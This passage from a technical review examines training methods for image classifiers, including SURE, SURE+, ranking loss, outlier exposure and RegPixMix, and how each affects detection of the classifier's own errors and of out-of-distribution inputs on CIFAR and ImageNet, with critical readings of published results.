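Suppose the network has been right about a clear photograph of a dog in 95% of epochs, and about a photograph of a dog's tail behind a sofa in 55%. If its MSPs are 0.98 and 0.90, the confidence gap is 0.08 and the required gap is 0.40, so the loss is 0.32. Training then pushes the first MSP up and the second down. Since the first can't exceed 1, the loss reaches zero only if the second falls to 0.60 or below. But the cross-entropy loss pushes the probability of "dog" up on both images, so the result is a compromise between the two losses.

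The required gap makes pairs with nearly equal records contribute little, which is useful because most training images have a nearly perfect record. It also pulls confidence towards the actual rate of success, since setting κ equal to c for every image would bring the loss to zero on all pairs. This fits Moon and colleagues' finding that calibration error fell from 4.5% to 1.2% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet110.

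The loss takes very little computation because the method compares each image in a batch only with the next one, and the last with the first. A batch of 128 images therefore requires 128 comparisons, out of 8,128 possible pairs.

Label smoothing lowers confidence most on the predictions that are likely to be right. The ranking loss does the opposite, so it should improve the ranking of errors, and in most tests it does. In Moon and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the excess AURC of ResNet110 from 7.3 to 4.2 on CIFAR-10, with accuracy almost unchanged, and from 46.5 to 36.9 on CIFAR-100. The gain for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 was small (5.1 to 4.8). In Zhu and colleagues' OpenMix paper, the loss raised ResNet110's AUROC for errors on CIFAR-10 from 90.13 to 93.59, but accuracy fell from 94.30% to 93.63%.

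#### Lower confidence on errors and the OOD test

Moon and colleagues also reported better OOD detection, but they tested only classifiers of CIFAR-10 and of house numbers. Zhu and colleagues also found an improvement on CIFAR-10, where AUROC on novel inputs rose from 89.85 to 91.21 with ResNet110. On CIFAR-100 it fell on all three networks, from 74.21 to 72.72 for ResNet110 and by 1.2 and 0.4 points for the other two. The ranking loss does help detect errors on CIFAR-100, where Li, Chen and colleagues measured a rise in AUROC from 87.00 to 88.07 with a ResNet-18. On this dataset, then, the loss improves detection of errors and worsens detection of novel inputs, the opposite of outlier exposure's effect.

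At least part of the drop may arise because methods score higher on the OOD test when they give misclassified ID images high confidence. Moon and colleagues noted that this puts their method at a disadvantage, since the ranking loss lowers that confidence. ResNet110 misclassifies about 27% of the CIFAR-100 test images. If the ranking loss lowered the AUROC between these errors and the novel images by 5.6 points, that change alone would account for the whole observed drop. On CIFAR-10, where about 6% of answers are wrong, the same change would lower the overall AUROC by only 0.3 points.

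### The cosine classifier

The last layer of an ordinary network computes each logit by multiplying the image's feature vector f with a weight vector w_k for class k. The result depends on the angle between the two vectors and on their lengths. SURE replaces this layer with a cosine classifier, which keeps only the angle:

logit for class k = τ × cos(f, w_k)

Here τ is a fixed constant. Li, Chen and colleagues argue that this helps with hard images because these lie at similar angles to several class vectors and so get more evenly spread probabilities.

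But the length of the feature vector can also carry information. Suppose an image's feature vector has cosines of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with three class vectors of length 1. An ordinary last layer gives an MSP of 0.95 if the feature vector has length 10 and 0.52 if it has length 2. A cosine classifier with τ = 10 gives 0.95 in both cases. Novel images often activate a network's features more weakly than ID images do. When they do, the cosine classifier discards information that could help detect them. LogitNorm avoids a similar loss of information by dividing the logits by their length only in training.

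### SURE on the classifier's own errors

Li, Chen and colleagues trained five kinds of network, held back 10% of the training images to choose settings, and averaged the results over three runs. They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with many combinations of the recipe's parts. The table gives the full recipe, the recipe with one part left out, and two simpler alternatives.

| Training | Accuracy | Errors: AUROC | AURC |
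| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 75.87 | 87.00 | 69.44 |
| FMFP (SAM and SWA only) | 77.82 | 88.59 | 55.03 |
| SURE | 80.49 | 88.73 | 45.81 |
| SURE without the ranking loss | 79.88 | 88.50 | 48.58 |
| SURE without SAM | 79.63 | 88.51 | 49.14 |
| SURE without the cosine classifier | 79.17 | 88.70 | 49.96 |
| SURE without RegMixup | 78.24 | 88.14 | 55.01 |
| SURE without SWA | 79.10 | 87.44 | 56.39 |

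SWA and RegMixup matter most, but leaving out any part of SURE worsens the AURC. Compared with FMFP, SURE mainly raises accuracy, by 2.7 points. It raises AUROC by only 0.14 points, which is within the variation between runs. With perfect ranking in both methods, the higher accuracy alone would produce about two-thirds of the drop in AURC from FMFP to SURE.

The ranking loss does little once the network already trains for flat minima. Adding it to FMFP alone made the AURC slightly worse (56.24 against 55.03). The cosine classifier used alone lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and raised the AURC to 78.14, so its small benefit within SURE depends on the other parts. (Two rows of the published table, for different combinations, have identical figures in every column, so at least one of them must be a copying mistake. Neither appears above.)

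SURE beat the published results for OpenMix on both ranking measures in all four comparisons, without using outliers and with a tenth less training data. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, for example, SURE had an AURC of 1.79 and an AUROC of 96.18, while OpenMix had 2.32 and 94.81. OpenMix combined with FMFP, which Zhu and colleagues had also tried, is a fairer comparison. That combination had an AURC of 1.70 on the same kind of network, and 3.58 on the DenseNet, where SURE had 3.51. On CIFAR-10, outliers and flat-minima training together did about as well as SURE's five parts.

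SURE clearly failed in one case, a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. It had the highest accuracy, 98.92%, but its AURC (0.86) and AUROC (94.37) were worse than FMFP's (0.46 and 97.15). On 10,000 test images, SURE makes about 108 errors and FMFP about 124, but a threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers also accepts about 30 of SURE's errors and about 20 of FMFP's. RegMixup is the likely cause, since the transformer's AUROC was 94.30 with RegMixup alone and 95.76 with ordinary fine-tuning.

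On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, SURE lowered the average AURC of a DenseNet from 309 to 229. Li, Chen and colleagues also tested SURE on mislabelled training data and on rare classes, where its accuracy was competitive with that of methods designed for those problems. Their main experiments included no novel inputs.

### From SURE to SURE+

Li and colleagues, two of whom had worked on SURE, started from that recipe and changed one thing at a time. Each row of the table after SURE keeps the changes in the rows above it. All figures are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with the MSP as the only score, and paired figures are for near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. The DS-AURC covers errors and novel inputs together.

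| Training | Accuracy | DS-AURC | OOD AUROC | AURC, errors only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 77.32 | 202.38 / 367.56 | 80.82 / 79.31 | 61.64 |
| SURE | 80.55 | 199.05 / 393.25 | 79.23 / 74.24 | 44.59 |
| Remove the cosine classifier | 80.36 | 188.42 / 367.92 | 80.50 / 76.42 | 44.66 |
| Remove the ranking loss | 80.68 | 187.34 / 352.49 | 80.51 / 77.40 | 43.68 |
| Replace SWA with a moving average | 80.63 | 185.28 / 420.08 | – | – |
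| Recompute batch normalisation | 80.54 | 183.61 / 355.63 | 80.91 / 77.69 | 43.72 |
| Replace SAM with F-SAM | 80.79 | 181.86 / 368.00 | 81.14 / 77.16 | 43.29 |
| Add RegPixMix (SURE+) | 81.66 | 173.45 / 314.04 | 82.06 / 82.95 | 39.44 |

(Li and colleagues give the last two columns only once for the moving average. The accuracy in that row matches the version with recomputed batch normalisation, so the figures stand there.)

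SURE lowered the AURC for errors by 28% but worsened OOD detection, reducing AUROC by 1.6 points on near-OOD inputs and 5.1 points on far-OOD inputs. On the mixed test, DS-AURC improved by 2% with near-OOD inputs, where the two effects nearly cancelled, and got 7% worse with far-OOD inputs.

#### Removing two parts

Dropping the cosine classifier improved the DS-AURC by 5% on near-OOD inputs and 6% on far-OOD inputs, while the AURC for errors stayed the same. The improvement therefore came from detecting novel inputs, which fits the idea that the length of the feature vector helps detect them. The cosine classifier seems to have harmed the output probabilities more than the features. When Li and colleagues added KNN as a second score, SURE's near-OOD DS-AURC fell from 199 to 183, slightly better than the 187 of the version without the cosine classifier.

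Dropping the ranking loss had a smaller effect, improving results by under 1% on near-OOD inputs and 4% on far-OOD inputs. The far-OOD gain agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that this loss harms OOD detection on CIFAR-100. Dropping the loss didn't worsen the AURC for errors, which fits the earlier sign that flat-minima training makes it redundant.

#### A moving average and its statistics

SWA gives equal weight to each set of weights it collects. An exponential moving average (EMA) gives more weight to recent ones:

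θ_EMA ← τ θ_EMA + (1 − τ) θ

where θ are the current weights and τ is slightly below 1. With τ = 0.999, weights from a thousand steps ago count about 37% as much as the current ones. Li and colleagues prefer EMA because it depends less on the learning-rate schedule.

By itself, this step improved the near-OOD figure by 1% but made the far-OOD figure 19% worse. At test time, batch normalisation layers rescale each feature using a mean and variance stored during training, but averaged weights produce features with a different mean and variance. Li and colleagues therefore recompute the stored values by running the whole training set through the finished network once, without changing any weights. This lowered the far-OOD DS-AURC from 420 to 356, reversing most of the increase.

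The mismatch hardly changed accuracy (80.63% before the correction and 80.54% after) or the near-OOD figure, so checking only those would have missed a large loss in far-OOD detection. Together, the two steps made near-OOD results 2% better than with SWA and far-OOD results 1% worse, so switching to EMA brought little benefit.

#### F-SAM

SAM takes the gradient at a point uphill from the current weights. As Li and colleagues describe it, F-SAM ("friendly" SAM) minimises a mixture of the loss there and the loss at the current weights:

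γ L(θ) + (1 − γ) L(θ + ε)

In the earlier example of a narrow valley with loss 50w², a weight of 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.01, an ordinary step landed at the bottom and SAM overshot to −0.10. With γ = 0.5, F-SAM uses a gradient of 7, halfway between 2 and 12, and lands at −0.05. F-SAM thus still moves away from narrow valleys, but not as far as SAM does.

Near-OOD results improved by 1% and far-OOD results got 3% worse. The corresponding changes in OOD AUROC (up 0.2 and down 0.5) are no larger than the standard deviations between runs, so this step probably had no effect on CIFAR-100.

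#### PixMix and RegPixMix

PixMix distorts a training photograph by combining it with other pictures. It sometimes applies a random change to the photograph first, such as a rotation. Then, one to four times, it picks either another altered copy of the photograph or a picture from a collection of textures, and combines it with the result so far using a randomly chosen operation. The label doesn't change, so a dog overlaid with a pattern still counts fully as "dog". Mixup would split the label of such a blend, and OpenMix would assign part of it to the reject class.

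RegPixMix applies the idea behind RegMixup to PixMix. It keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a cross-entropy loss on the distorted one. The complete SURE+ loss is the sum of the cross-entropy on clean images, the RegMixup loss on blends and the RegPixMix loss, all with equal weight.

RegPixMix was the most useful addition. It improved the DS-AURC by 5% on near-OOD inputs and 15% on far-OOD inputs, raised far-OOD AUROC by nearly six points, and lowered the AURC for errors by 9%. PixMix alone gave a worse DS-AURC than ordinary training on both tests (210 and 374), so the gain must depend on the rest of the recipe, perhaps on the clean images that RegPixMix keeps in the loss.

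Although Li and colleagues describe SURE+ as needing no external OOD data, RegPixMix needs a collection of outside pictures, which it never treats as outliers. One of the four far-OOD test sets also consists of textures, and the published averages don't show how much that set contributes to the gain.

### Errors, novel inputs and accuracy

With all the changes combined, SURE+ detected both OOD inputs and errors better than ordinary training. OOD AUROC rose by 1.2 points on near-OOD inputs and 3.6 on far-OOD inputs, and the AURC for errors fell by 36%. The DS-AURC fell by about 14% to 15% on both tests. SURE+ is one of the few recipes here that help with errors, near-OOD inputs and far-OOD inputs on CIFAR-100.

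A 4.3-point rise in accuracy explains a good part of this, since it would lower the AURC of a perfect ranking from about 28 to 18. The ranking probably improved as well, because the excess AURC fell by 36%, from about 34 to 21, while the number of errors fell by 19%. Li and colleagues don't report the AUROC for errors, which would help show whether the ranking improved.

Higher accuracy also raises the OOD AUROC, because it leaves fewer low-confidence errors among the ID images. Cen and colleagues found an AUROC of about 50 between misclassified and novel images with ordinary training on CIFAR-100. If that figure and the AUROC for correctly classified against novel images both stayed the same, 4.3 points of extra accuracy would raise the OOD AUROC by about 1.7 points, which is more than the whole near-OOD gain and about half of the far-OOD gain. By this estimate, SURE+ made fewer mistakes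 but didn't get better at telling near-OOD images from correctly classified ones.

### Results on ImageNet

Li and colleagues also used the recipes to fine-tune the pretrained transformer DINOv3 on ImageNet. The table also includes the two best single augmentations, and its last column gives the lowest DS-AURC obtained by pairing the MSP with one of the added OOD scores.

| Fine-tuning | Accuracy | OOD AUROC | AURC, errors only | DS-AURC, MSP only | DS-AURC, best added score |
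| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 86.89 | 81.69 / 90.63 | 28.28 | 168.33 / 48.07 | 146.42 / 39.29 |
| AugMix | 87.72 | 81.77 / 91.04 | 25.84 | 163.74 / 44.63 | 140.45 / 35.67 |
| PixMix | 87.32 | 81.38 / 90.04 | 27.13 | 167.34 / 48.95 | 139.82 / 37.35 |
| SURE | 87.94 | 82.70 / 91.50 | 24.30 | 157.07 / 42.13 | 151.03 / 36.52 |
| SURE+ | 88.49 | 83.05 / 92.56 | 22.54 | 156.00 / 38.07 | 144.71 / 31.56 |

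With the MSP, SURE improves on ordinary fine-tuning for both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs, which it does not do on CIFAR-100. SURE+ adds another 10% on far-OOD inputs but less than 1% on near-OOD inputs.

SURE+ loses its clear lead on near-OOD inputs when a second score is available. Li and colleagues write that SURE+ has the best DS-AURC with most added scores, but its best near-OOD result, 144.71, is only 1% better than that of ordinary fine-tuning. PixMix and AugMix alone do better, both with a score that measures how far an image's features are from the class averages. SURE does worse than ordinary fine-tuning on near-OOD inputs. SURE+ remains clearly ahead on far-OOD inputs.

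Most of the intermediate steps changed the ImageNet results too little to interpret. The step that recomputes batch normalisation gives a rough estimate of the noise, because vision transformers normally have no batch normalisation layers and the step should do nothing. The DS-AURC still went from 157.56 to 156.98 on near-OOD inputs and from 43.86 to 42.36 on far-OOD inputs. If this network has no such layers either, differences of that size are noise. The near-OOD difference between SURE and SURE+ with the MSP alone (157.07 against 156.00) is then in doubt, but the far-OOD gain from RegPixMix (42.75 to 38.07) is about three times as large as the far-OOD noise.

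### Doubts about the comparison

The DS-AURC is optimistic because its thresholds are chosen using the test answers. This matters more for the added scores than for the MSP alone, where it matters little because there is only one score to threshold. With the MSP, the ordinary network's DS-AURC (202.38) is almost the same as its plain AURC on the mixed test (202.59). Li and colleagues also tuned the settings of the added scores on validation data that included novel images, which a user may not have.

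One set of results contradicts the definition of the DS-AURC. An input must clear both thresholds, so swapping the OOD and ID scores shouldn't change the result. Li and colleagues report a near-OOD DS-AURC of 198 with VIM (a score that combines logits and features) as the OOD score and the MSP as the ID score, but 673 with the roles reversed. They conclude that VIM is a poor ID score. It may well be, but either threshold can be set so that its score has no effect, so the DS-AURC should have stayed at or below 203. The code must differ from the definition, so small differences between added scores deserve little trust.

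Li and colleagues claim that removing any single component makes the results noticeably worse. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it makes a sequence of changes to the recipe and never removes one part from the finished SURE+. The effect of each change may depend on the order in which they made them. They also say they kept only the parts that helped on both ID and OOD data. If they judged this by the test results in the table, the final recipe will look somewhat better there than it would on new data.

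Training with SURE+ takes about six times as much computation as ordinary training, because each step processes a clean, a blended and a distorted version of every image and computes two gradients. Kim and colleagues' ensemble of five ordinary networks takes slightly less computation to train but more to run. Li and colleagues didn't compare SURE+ with that ensemble.

They also left out outlier exposure and OpenMix, and name training with outliers as future work. Outlier exposure would be a strong competitor on far-OOD inputs. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, it raised the OOD AUROC of ResNet110 by 12 points, compared with 3.6 for SURE+ here, although the networks and test sets differ. It would probably do worse at detecting errors. OpenMix could replace RegMixup in the recipe, since it combined well with flat-minima training on CIFAR-10, but Zhu and colleagues reported only error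 detection for that combination.

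## What explains the trade-off

Outlier exposure, LogitNorm and label smoothing all worsened the ranking of errors, but SURE+ improved both kinds of detection on CIFAR-100, so the conflict isn't inevitable. There are four possible explanations for the damage, each of which fits only some of the cases. The two kinds of detection may need different scores, although the MSP is used for both. Alternatively, training may pack each class too tightly in the network's feature space, lower the confidence of correct answers, or change how many answers are correct.

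### One score for two jobs

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out which probabilities a network would output if it minimised the outlier exposure loss perfectly. Take any image x. Let p_in be the density of ID images at x (how common such images are in the ID data) and p_out the density of training outliers there. Let q_k be the true probability that x belongs to class k, given that it comes from the ID data. With an outlier weight of λ, the part of the expected loss that depends on x is

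−[ (p_in q_1 + λ p_out / K) log p_1 + … + (p_in q_K + λ p_out / K) log p_K ]

For a sum of this form, the best probabilities p_k are proportional to the numbers that multiply the logarithms. Those numbers add up to p_in + λ p_out, so

p_k = w q_k + (1 − w) / K, with w = p_in / (p_in + λ p_out)

The ideal output mixes the true class probabilities with the uniform distribution. The weight w is the probability that x is an ID image, if outliers turn up λ times as often as ID images. The largest of these probabilities is

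MSP = 1/K + w (q_max − 1/K)

So the MSP depends on the product of two quantities, how likely x is to be ID and how far the probability of its best class is above chance. For example, a ten-class network can output an MSP of 0.55 when it assigns equal probability to the image being ID or an outlier, but all of the ID probability to one class (w = 0.5, q_max = 1). It can also output 0.55 when it assigns no probability to the image being an outlier, but splits the ID probability almost evenly between two classes (w = 1, q_max = 0.55).

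This can rank errors in the wrong order. In an example with ten classes and λ = 0.5, the usual weight for images, one ID image is unusual but clear, such as a dog photographed from directly above. Its true top probability is 0.98, but outliers are a third denser there than ID images (p_out = 4/3 × p_in), so w = 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. Another ID image is typical but ambiguous, with a true top probability of 0.70 and no outliers nearby, so w = 1.

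| Image | q_max | w | MSP under outlier exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unusual but clear | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.628 |
| Typical but ambiguous | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |

The network misclassifies 2% of images of the first kind and 30% of the second, yet it ranks the first kind lower once the outlier density passes about 93% of the ID density. This ranking is correct for OOD detection, because an image in a region full of outliers is more likely to be novel.

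#### When outliers and ID images don't overlap

For an ideal network, the conflict arises only if outliers overlap with ID images. Without overlap, w is 1 for every ID image, so the network outputs the true class probabilities for these, as it would after ordinary training, and uniform probabilities for outliers. Its MSP then both ranks errors as well as any score can and puts every outlier at the bottom. Any remaining harm must come from imperfect learning.

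How much the two overlap in practice is partly measurable. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR with photographs from the OpenImages collection as outliers, and gave it an extra output that estimates w directly. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, this output let through 0.04% of held-out OpenImages photographs. For CIFAR-100 the figure was 0.08%. For the great majority of ID images, then, w must be close to 1. (Traces of resizing may make the two sources easier to tell apart than their contents would.)

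This doesn't settle the matter, for two reasons. First, FPR95 ignores the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images, and a network misclassifies only about 5% of CIFAR-10 images, so the ranking of errors could depend heavily on the images FPR95 ignores. Second, results depend on the choice of outliers. The same extra output failed to reject 54% of 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR was drawn, after training on CIFAR-10 and 85% after training on CIFAR-100. These rates are partly due to pictures of CIFAR's own classes in the collection. Zhu and colleagues, who found the damage to error ranking, used a different set of outliers and didn't measure its overlap with CIFAR.

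#### Separating the two signals

A reject class lets the network assign 1 − w to rejection instead of to the known classes. With the same outlier weight, the ideal output is w q_k for each known class and 1 − w for the reject class. The unusual but clear image then gets 0.588 for its top class and 0.40 for rejection, and the ambiguous image gets 0.70 and 0.

A reject class removes the conflict only if the user renormalises the probabilities of the original classes. Without this step, the top probabilities still rank the two images wrongly, and by a slightly wider margin than under outlier exposure. Dividing the K known probabilities by their sum, w, recovers q_k. The scores then become 0.98 and 0.70, which is the right order, and the reject probability can still be used to detect novel inputs.

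The formula implies that the output of a network trained with outlier exposure still contains the same information. If at least one known class is certainly wrong for an image, the output probability of that class is (1 − w)/K. Multiplying the smallest output probability by K therefore gives an estimate of 1 − w, from which one can calculate q_max. In the example this gives about 1.00 and 0.70, if the ambiguous image could belong to only two classes. A real network's smallest probabilities are probably too noisy for this to work as well, but the correction needs no retraining.

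The reject class does not worsen OOD detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues used several methods to train networks with the same design and training schedule, and averaged FPR95 over five pairings of ID data and outliers.

| Training and score | Mean FPR95, novel inputs |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary, MSP | 60.83 |
| Outlier exposure, MSP | 19.53 |
| Reject class, one minus the reject probability | 19.29 |
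| Reject class, largest known-class probability | 19.58 |
| Classifier plus separate ID-or-outlier output, that output alone | 18.89 |
| Classifier plus separate ID-or-outlier output, combined score | 18.35 |

All the methods that train on outliers detect novel inputs about equally well, so the uniform target has no advantage that offsets its damage to error ranking. Accuracy was also similar. On CIFAR-10 it was 95.16% with ordinary training, 95.06% with outlier exposure and 95.21% with a reject class, and on CIFAR-100 it was 77.16%, 77.19% and 77.61%.

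Mixing class information into the OOD score helps with some novel inputs. For the CIFAR-10 network with a reject class, the reject probability alone let through 2.4% of house numbers, compared with 7.5% for the largest known-class probability. But it did worse on CIFAR-100 images, which are near-OOD, letting through 72.0% compared with 55.2%. That is also worse than the 60.4% let through by a network trained without outliers. A network can still be uncertain which class a near-OOD image belongs to, even if its training outliers included nothing similar. This is a good reason to use the product as an OOD score, but not to use it for ranking errors.

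Using two networks avoids the conflict. Bitterwolf and colleagues combined an ordinary classifier with a second network that separates ID inputs from outliers. The average FPR95 was 15.96% on CIFAR-10 and 33.38% on CIFAR-100, about the same as with outlier exposure (15.20% and 35.03%). The ordinary classifier never trained on outliers, so its MSP ranks errors just as well as before, but the system has to run two networks on every image.

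#### Cases without outliers

Energy-based training with outliers is a clear example of imperfect learning. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that its ideal solution involves no conflict, since the softmax probabilities equal q_k and the energy depends only on w. In their experiments, though, accuracy fell from 95.16% to 94.13% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.16% to 73.47% on CIFAR-100, and Kim and colleagues also saw it fall. The ideal solution would have lost no accuracy, so the networks must have fallen short of it.

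The derivation also doesn't explain the trade-off for methods that don't use outliers, such as label smoothing and LogitNorm. Label smoothing amounts to giving every image the same w, 1 − α, which doesn't change the ideal ranking, yet it lowered AUROC by up to ten points on CIFAR-10. For these methods, the idea of one score for two jobs holds only in a looser sense, in that OOD scores such as the energy rank errors worse than the MSP does on the same network.

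LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, found that OOD detectors trained without outliers tend to confuse errors with novel inputs. Across four detectors on CIFAR-10, FPR95 ranged from 11% to 37% when the ID test images were all correctly classified, and from 39% to 85% when they were all misclassified. An ordinary OOD score therefore already contains much information about errors.

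LeVine and colleagues' own method, AbeT, relies on the resemblance between misclassified images and novel inputs. The network divides its logits by a temperature that a small extra layer computes from each image. Training can lower the loss on images the network gets wrong by raising their temperature, and novel inputs then tend to get high temperatures too. LeVine and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits as ID data and textures as novel inputs. After three passes through the training data, when the network classified 88% of its training images correctly, the AUROC was 95.5. After eight passes, with 98% correct, it was 7.9, far worse than guessing. They conclude that the method needs misclassified training images to learn from. The result after the first pass fits this less well, because the AUROC was only 37.3 even though the network misclassified more than half of the training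 images. If they are right, though, learning about errors can help a network detect novel inputs instead of making it worse at this.

### Tightly packed classes

Zhu and colleagues blame the tight packing of classes in feature space, which they measure by feature space uniformity (FSU):

FSU = π_intra / π_inter

FSU is the ratio π_intra/π_inter, where π_intra is the average distance between two images of the same class and π_inter is the average distance between the centres of two classes. Outlier exposure lowered FSU on CIFAR and pushed the class centres farther apart, while OpenMix left the classes less compact. The OpenMix paper argues that outlier exposure's uniform target works like label smoothing, packing each class so tightly that the features lose information about how hard each image is.

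Their explanation of why this affects the two tasks differently draws on the familiarity hypothesis, which Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed in 2022. As Zhu and colleagues summarise it, images from unknown classes activate a network's features less strongly than ID images do. A detector then responds to the absence of familiar features and doesn't need to detect new ones. Researchers in open-set recognition, a near-synonym for OOD detection, describe many scores this way. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023), for example, classes the MSP as a familiarity score.

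On this hypothesis, errors are harder to detect than novel inputs. A lorry has few of the features of cats, dogs and horses, but a dog that the network misclassifies as a cat probably has many familiar features, including some typical of cats. The dog lies closer than the lorry in feature space to the cats that the network classifies correctly, so measuring familiarity alone won't reveal the mistake.

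Zhu and colleagues infer that the two tasks respond differently when FSU changes from its level after ordinary training:

| FSU, compared with ordinary training | Novel inputs | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Much lower | Worse, because most novel images land among the ID classes | Worse |
| Lower | Better, because tighter classes overlap less with novel images | Worse, because errors move in with correct answers |
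| Higher | Better, because more novel images land in sparse regions | Better, because features respond less strongly to errors |
| Much higher | Worse, because ID images activate the features too weakly | Worse, for the same reason |

So a middle range, somewhat above the level of ordinary training, should be good for detecting both novel inputs and the classifier's own errors. Seven kinds of training, including outlier exposure, LogitNorm, FMFP and OpenMix, have been placed on a curve of this shape, and their positions are reported to agree with the measured effects.

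That curve is an illustration that wasn't fitted to data, and its heights don't correspond to measured AUROCs. It is also hard to contradict for novel inputs, because a moderate change in either direction is supposed to help OOD detection and a large one to hurt it, so almost any result fits. For instance, Mixup and CutMix made ImageNet features less varied, and the resulting networks were worse at detecting novel inputs. The account can explain this by calling the compression excessive. Its prediction for errors is more definite, because any drop in FSU below the ordinary level should make them harder to detect.

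The evidence for that prediction is a correlation across a few training methods. Each method changes the labels, the size of the logits and usually the accuracy along with FSU, so any of these could be responsible. A causal test would have to change FSU and hold the others constant.

The reasoning also has a gap, since tighter packing needn't affect the ranking of errors. Suppose correct answers lie up to 2 units from the centre of their predicted class and errors lie 4 units away. If training halves every distance to the centres, FSU halves too. Correct answers now lie up to 1 unit away and errors 2, so distance to the centre separates them as well as before. Compression does harm only if it pulls errors inwards by a larger factor than correct answers, and FSU can't measure this because it averages over all images of a class.

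Features can't fully explain the trade-off. Replacing the MSP with the energy score lowered a fixed CIFAR-10 network's AUROC on errors by 2.7 points, although its features stayed the same. Li and colleagues found that CutMix harmed the output probabilities more than the underlying features. Some of the apparent damage to the network may therefore be in its last layer, which is much easier to replace.

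### Lower confidence on correct answers

Outlier exposure lowered the average confidence of correct answers, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that this makes them harder to separate from errors.

Lowering all the scores uniformly can't worsen the ranking, because it leaves their order unchanged. More generally, Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two scores have the same AUROC on every possible pair of distributions if and only if a strictly increasing function turns one into the other. Such scores also have the same FPR95, because the threshold moves with them. The average confidence of correct answers can therefore drop a long way without affecting the ranking. The ranking can get worse only if the drop is uneven and pushes some correct answers below errors they used to score above.

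The formula for outlier exposure shows one source of unevenness. The ideal network lowers an image's top probability by

q_max − MSP = (1 − w)(q_max − 1/K)

If w is the same for all images, more confident answers lose more confidence, but the order stays the same. The order can change only when w varies from image to image, as in the example, where the unusual dog loses 0.352 and the ambiguous image loses nothing. In this form, the explanation from lower confidence describes the effect of using one score for two jobs, so the two explanations are the same.

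Unevenness can also arise without outliers, because shrinking all logits in proportion doesn't lower all confidences in proportion. Suppose a three-class network gives one image the logits 3, 0.9 and 0.9, and another the logits 3, 1.7 and −5. Their MSPs are 0.80 and 0.79. Halving all the logits changes the MSPs to 0.59 and 0.65, so the second image now has the higher one. The first image has two competing classes and the second has only one, and the number of competing classes affects the MSP more when logits are small. This may be part of what happens with LogitNorm and with penalties on the size of the logits, both of which make the logits much smaller than usual. Temperature scaling changes the AUROC a little for the same reason.

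Testing the explanation properly would require the classifier's confidence on each image, for errors as well as correct answers. Zhu and colleagues' plot of confidence shows only the average for correct answers. Their histograms for FMFP include both groups and show that confidence fell mainly on the errors.

### Changed accuracy

Training changes which inputs a classifier gets wrong, and this alone can change its AUROC and AURC, sometimes in opposite directions. This can explain RegMixup's lower AUROC on CIFAR-10 and much of SURE+'s lower AURC, but not mixup's lower AUROC on CIFAR-10. It accounts for only a small part of LogitNorm's damage on CIFAR-100.

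With outlier exposure, the drop in accuracy mostly hides the damage to error detection. On CIFAR-100, ResNet110 lost about two points of accuracy, and its AUROC for errors fell from 84.9 to 83.8. If outlier exposure had only turned the least confident correct answers into errors, without changing any confidence scores, the AUROC would have risen to 87 or 88. This assumption is extreme, since the new errors won't all have come from the bottom of the ranking, but it shows the direction of the effect. If accuracy had stayed the same, the AUROC would probably have fallen further.

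Accuracy played no part in the trade-off when only the score on a finished network changed, or when label smoothing worsened the CIFAR-10 WideResNet's ranking. Accuracy changes are common, but their effect is best subtracted before looking for the cause of the rest of the trade-off.

### The same conflict on corrupted images

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, measured how OOD methods affect accuracy on noisy or blurred photographs of known classes. They fine-tuned ordinary classifiers with outliers, then tested them on clean images, images with added Gaussian noise, and novel inputs. For the CIFAR classifiers, the outliers were downscaled ImageNet images. For a classifier trained on 200 ImageNet classes, they were images from 800 other ImageNet classes. The table shows results for ordinary training, outlier exposure and the researchers' own method, DUL.

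| ID data and training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | FPR95, novel inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 96.11 | 87.35 | 41.96 |
| CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | 96.04 | 72.57 | 6.63 |
| CIFAR-10, DUL | 96.02 | 88.01 | 5.89 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 80.99 | 55.95 | 74.63 |
| CIFAR-100, outlier exposure | 80.21 | 45.48 | 22.29 |
| CIFAR-100, DUL | 81.30 | 56.27 | 12.49 |
| ImageNet-200, ordinary | 85.15 | 74.84 | 58.23 |
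| ImageNet-200, outlier exposure | 84.92 | 74.75 | 53.62 |
| ImageNet-200, DUL | 85.65 | 75.59 | 49.14 |

Outlier exposure hardly changed accuracy on clean images but lowered the CIFAR classifiers' accuracy on noisy ones by 10 to 15 points. The 2025 paper on OOD detection reported a similar loss of over 10%. On ImageNet, outlier exposure caused no measurable loss and brought little benefit. The loss also depended on the kind of corruption. On CIFAR-10, the error rate rose from 42% to 82% on images distorted as if seen through frosted glass, but only from 15.6% to 17.1% on out-of-focus images.

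The choice of outliers may have worsened the trade-off on CIFAR-10. ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds along with cats, lorries and ships, so some of the outlier images showed CIFAR-10's own classes. Training on these images teaches the network to be unsure about classes such as dogs. With a different outlier set, TIN-597 from the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, accuracy on noisy images fell only to 80.5%. But on CIFAR-100, the switch made almost no difference (46.3% compared with 45.5%).

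#### A bound on the loss

Zhang and colleagues support their findings with a theorem, which they take to show that the conflict is built into the training objective:

loss on shifted images ≥ C − √2 × average of √(L_out − log K) − 2d

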